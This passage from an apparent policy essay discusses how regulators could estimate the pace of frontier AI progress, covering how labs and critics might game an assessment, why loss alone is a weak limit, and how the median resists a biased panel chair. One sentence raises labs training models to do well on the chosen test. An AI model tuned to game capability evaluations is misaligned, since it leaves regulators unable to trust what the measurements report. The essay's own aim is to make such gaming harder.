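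Parties will also try to game the rules. A lab could move its most automated work outside the sample, or train models to do well on the chosen test. Critics could nominate people who leak. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December but identified drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and would have to work under any such limit, but anyone can check the argument. An assessor can make gaming harder by using several measures and drawing extra samples without notice. It should also penalise false statements, since even a $1 fine made experts much more honest in a laboratory setting.

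A politically chosen chair could do more damage than any lab, so the chair should not be able to rewrite the questions, remove a dissent or change an evaluator's estimate. Using the median estimate instead of the average also gives some protection. Suppose five evaluators say 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and the chair adds two allies who both say 5%. The average falls from 70% to 51%, but the median falls only to 65%. The median would not help if the chair could appoint most of the panel, so someone else should choose the majority. Labs and critics should also each be able to reject a few candidates.

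A figure like 69% looks more exact than it is, because the assumptions above produced answers from 53% to 87%. An assessor should publish that range and the ratios behind it, so that anyone who disagrees can say which ratio is wrong and recalculate. Officials may not need a narrower range. Requiring labs to report how fast their models are improving would be cheap and worthwhile at either end of it, whereas a decision to halt development would also depend on how dangerous a speed-up would be, which is a separate question.
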